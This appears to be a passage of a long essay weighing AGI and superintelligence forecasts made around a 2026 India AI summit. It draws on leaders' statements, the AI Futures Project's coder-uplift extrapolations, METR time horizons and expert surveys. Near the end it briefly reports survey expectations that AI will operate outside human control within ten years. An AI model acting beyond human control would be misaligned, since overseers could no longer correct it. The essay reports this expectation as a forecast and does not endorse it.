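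Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a longer timeline than Altman, and for AGI rather than superintelligence. On 18 February he said that AGI could be five to eight years away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years". By AGI he meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including creativity, long-term planning and reliability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. Asked whether current systems had reached AGI, he told the summit "I don't think we are there yet", NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports. One reason was that developers train a model and then freeze it, so it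 cannot keep learning as people do.

Hassabis put AGI several years after Altman's date for superintelligence. Their definitions partly explain this odd order, because a system could outdo every physicist and still be unable to learn a new job. The two men also disagree about AI's ability to do research. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* discusses an interview in which Hassabis asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. He thought AI was still far from that.

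Google's chief executive gave no date for superintelligence. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) spoke of "hyperprogress", then mostly discussed infrastructure, weather forecasts for farmers and training.

The Indian business leaders were more interested in who would own AI than in when superintelligence would come. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Mukesh Ambani of Reliance Industries said India "cannot afford to rent intelligence" and promised to cut the price of AI as Reliance had cut the price of mobile data. Roshni Nadar Malhotra of the software company HCLTech came closest to disputing Altman's emphasis on data centres, saying the competitive edge was "clarity of thinking", not computing power.

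Yann LeCun, the French-American computer scientist who used to lead Meta's AI research, gave the clearest direct answer. When asked shortly after Altman's speech whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he said, "Possibly not in mine" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). He seems to have meant his lifetime, because *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit* (Deepali, 2026) reports him saying that human-level AI could come gradually, within the lifetimes of younger people. LeCun was 65, so he was probably thinking of the 2040s or later.

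| Speaker | Occasion | Milestone | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Davos, January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | January 2028 |
| Altman | Summit, 19 February | Early versions of superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| Amodei | Summit, 19 February | AI better than most people at most tasks | Within "a few years" |
| Hassabis | Summit, 18 February and after | AGI with the full range of human abilities | About 2031 to 2034 |
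| LeCun | Summit, 19 February | Superintelligence | Perhaps after his lifetime |

### The row over energy

The Express Adda interview the next day caused a louder argument, about AI's energy use rather than takeoff. Anant Goenka asked about a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman said it was fair to worry about AI's total energy use, but objected to comparing the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the audience laughed when he said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He meant about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time.

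Gizmodo quoted online posts calling the remark "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman". Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Tom's Hardware wrote that Altman had stoked controversy, and months later TechRadar made the comparison its quote of the day.

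Several outlets led with the warning about takeoff. The Decoder put "the world is not prepared" in its headline, and so did Tech Newsday, whose story left out the energy remark. Nobody has published a full count of the coverage, but the energy comparison seems to have drawn more attention from general technology and business outlets, while the takeoff remark spread further among people who already followed AI.

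Altman's arithmetic was better than the mockery suggests. A growing person eats roughly 2.3 kilowatt-hours of food a day, or about 17,000 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, drawing 19 megawatts for 100 days, uses about 46 million kilowatt-hours, as much energy as 2,700 people eat in those 20 years. But one trained model can serve hundreds of millions of users, so its training uses very little energy per user.

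The comparison still fails as a defence of data centres, because people eat whether or not anybody trains a model. AI's electricity use adds to the energy they consume as food. Parents do not raise children to get questions answered, so Vembu's objection doesn't depend on the numbers.

### Whether language models can get there

LeCun's objection to the forecast concerns how AI is being built. He asked the summit why AI could pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads when there were still no household robots, and no cars that could learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He answered that language models mostly retrieve information outside a few narrow domains, and that they do not understand the physical world. He wants to build "world models", which use images, video and other data to learn how a scene will change.

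At an event near Delhi that began two days after the summit exchange, Yann LeCun said, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs" (large language models) (ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*). Brown University (2026) reports that in April he told an audience that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion for world models, so he too has a commercial interest.

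The example of cars was weak, since on the same day Pichai described taking his parents through San Francisco in a fully autonomous Waymo. LeCun's point about the speed of learning is stronger, because Waymo's cars needed years of development and enormous amounts of data. But neither of Altman's examples of superintelligence requires driving or any other physical skill, so even if LeCun is right about robots, that doesn't affect a forecast about research.

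LeCun's description of language models as retrieval systems looks much less plausible now that Claude has supplied some of the central ideas for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no existing proof to retrieve. LeCun could reply that mathematics is one of his narrow domains, and the poor results from AI-run shops and Epoch AI's office tasks fit his view better than Altman's. The autumn's results therefore weaken his case against AI as a researcher much more than his case against AI as a chief executive.

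Gary Marcus (2025) made a narrower claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, arguing that pure scaling, meaning bigger models trained on more data, had failed to produce AGI after investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. The best reply is that the companies were already using other methods, such as training reasoning models and connecting them to tools.

Marcus can fairly count this as support, because he has argued for years that language models need to work with formal, rule-based systems, and the Riemann proof depended on such a system. He looks more right about the method than about the pace. A hybrid system that outdid the best scientists in 2028 would satisfy Altman's forecast, because Altman never promised that scale alone would produce superintelligence.

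At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which makes the test broader than Altman's.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest argument for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Larger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons. They also doubt that AI can far outperform people at most real work, because people will have good tools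 too.

Amodei accepts much of the first argument. He told the summit that even if the technology stayed at its February level, its economic impact could grow much larger, because adoption "just takes time", according to The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026). Altman has said similar things about the economy's inertia, so the dispute is about what slow adoption implies. It is strong evidence against a sudden economic transformation in 2028, but very little evidence against the existence of a system that does better research than the best scientists.

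Adoption can also be quick where the product is useful and easy to try. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Vishal Sikka, founder of the AI company Vianai, told the summit about a developer who had rebuilt a large public service alone in 14 days. A team of 15 had spent nine months on the original, which is nearly 300 times as many person-days. This is a single anecdote, and a second version is much easier to build because somebody has already worked out what it should do.

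The companies trying to build superintelligence are among the fastest adopters of AI. If AI speeds up their research, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay superintelligence. Slow adoption matters more for the half of Altman's standard that concerns executives, because a board has to let an AI run a company before anyone can see how well it does.

### Dates that have already failed

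In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forum post that discusses Hassabis's interview gives a history of such failed forecasts, from the 1950s to one by Amodei. Amodei's forecast was too early, but not by decades. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and in 2026 Der Spiegel put the figure for Anthropic's own AI systems at more than 80 per cent.

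Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel prize winners across most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 per cent. Models can prove famous theorems but run shops badly, so they still lack that breadth. Redwood's doubts therefore look sensible, though Anthropic may be right about part of its prediction.

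This history is a good reason to start from a low probability when a company announces a date, but cautious forecasters have also been wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at only 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

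A 60 per cent chance over 15 years, spread evenly, is about 6 per cent a year. The median expert would therefore have thought AI very unlikely to reach that point in the first year or so, but it did so twice. Simon's failed prediction is a poor guide now that machines already do much of what he predicted.

### Forecasters who expect fast progress

The best-known group forecasting early superintelligence is the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that he had pushed back his forecast dates (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

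In April he moved them earlier again. His median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. They gave the rapid growth of METR's time horizons as a main reason.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method in August. They define coding uplift as the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assume that the gain, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the automated coder at an uplift of 20, which gives:

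*months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which put the date about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. An April survey of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift of 4 and, after a correction, a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date up to roughly May 2027. With Kokotajlo's doubling time and an uplift of 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the date would be 2030.

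He was struck that three methods of extrapolation gave much the same answer. The methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, because he chose the inputs to all three and, according to the post, he and his colleagues may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. They also compared real-world progress with the AI 2027 scenario and found that it was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

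An automated coder would fall short of superintelligence. The group's next milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader's comment under the August post puts Kokotajlo's median for that less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029. Altman's date for early superintelligence is therefore no later than the dates given by a group known for early forecasts, and perhaps a little earlier. But Altman said only that it "may" arrive by then, and someone whose median is early 2029 should also consider 2028 a serious possibility.

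These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, which the group does not want. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo as saying that this is a proposal, not a prediction.

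The most direct case that Altman was too cautious came in the autumn, when Cotra responded to METR's study of Anthropic by pointing out that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Forecasters had not expected research to speed up so soon. In a survey by METR (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that progress on a combined measure of chips and software would accelerate threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, on a different measure, so the threefold acceleration has not happened yet, but 8 per cent now looks low.

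### Surveys, panels and markets

Most surveys give much later dates than Altman, but they ask about other things:

| Who answered | When | What they dated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers in all | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey, other wording | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
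| Metaculus, nearly 2,000 forecasts | February 2026 | AGI, by a four-part test | 2033 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel would judge it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 111 national security practitioners and policymakers | Published September 2026 | AGI | 2032 |

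None of these questions is about superintelligence in Altman's sense, and averaging the answers would be meaningless. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outdid every scientist but could not manage a shop would fail that definition, though it would meet Altman's standard. It might also fail the Metaculus test, which includes assembling a model car. A system that did every office job as well as a good professional would count as AGI for the panel, but it would not outdo the best people at anything. Altman's superintelligence could therefore arrive before or after the date given for AGI.

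Mantic's *By which years will AGI be released* reproduces a prediction question that uses another definition of AGI. Under this definition, a system's average score across ten kinds of mental ability must be more than 95 per cent. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent. A system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on the tenth would score exactly 95 per cent and fail.

The wording of a question can greatly change researchers' forecasts even when the meaning barely changes. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 69 years apart. Yet an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers' dates can also move quickly, as the median for every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year.

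The panel expected AGI later than its median date of 2050 suggests. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that this happens. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to 40 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The definition also requires AGI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and waiting for most of a panel to agree probably adds some years.

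The same experts expected much slower technical progress than there has been. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's is also about a fifth, it was already close to eight hours by the autumn.

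That is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are also too late, though it doesn't show by how much. Forecasters with earlier dates have a better recent record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* studied a group in which half expected human-level AI by 2030, and found that their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. The sceptical panel did not have such a good year, though one good year doesn't show that the group is right about 2030.

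The panel has slowly raised its estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. It uses a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 9 or above, so they took Altman's kind of future seriously, though their forecast was for 2040.

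The national security survey is closer to Altman. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives 2032 as the median best guess for AGI, and the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* says that most respondents expected superintelligence to follow closely. The respondents work with the risks of new technology but are not specialists in forecasting AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues disclose that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, supported the work. In the interview about the results, Tkeshelashvili says respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the survey's summary puts the share who expected that at 33 per cent.
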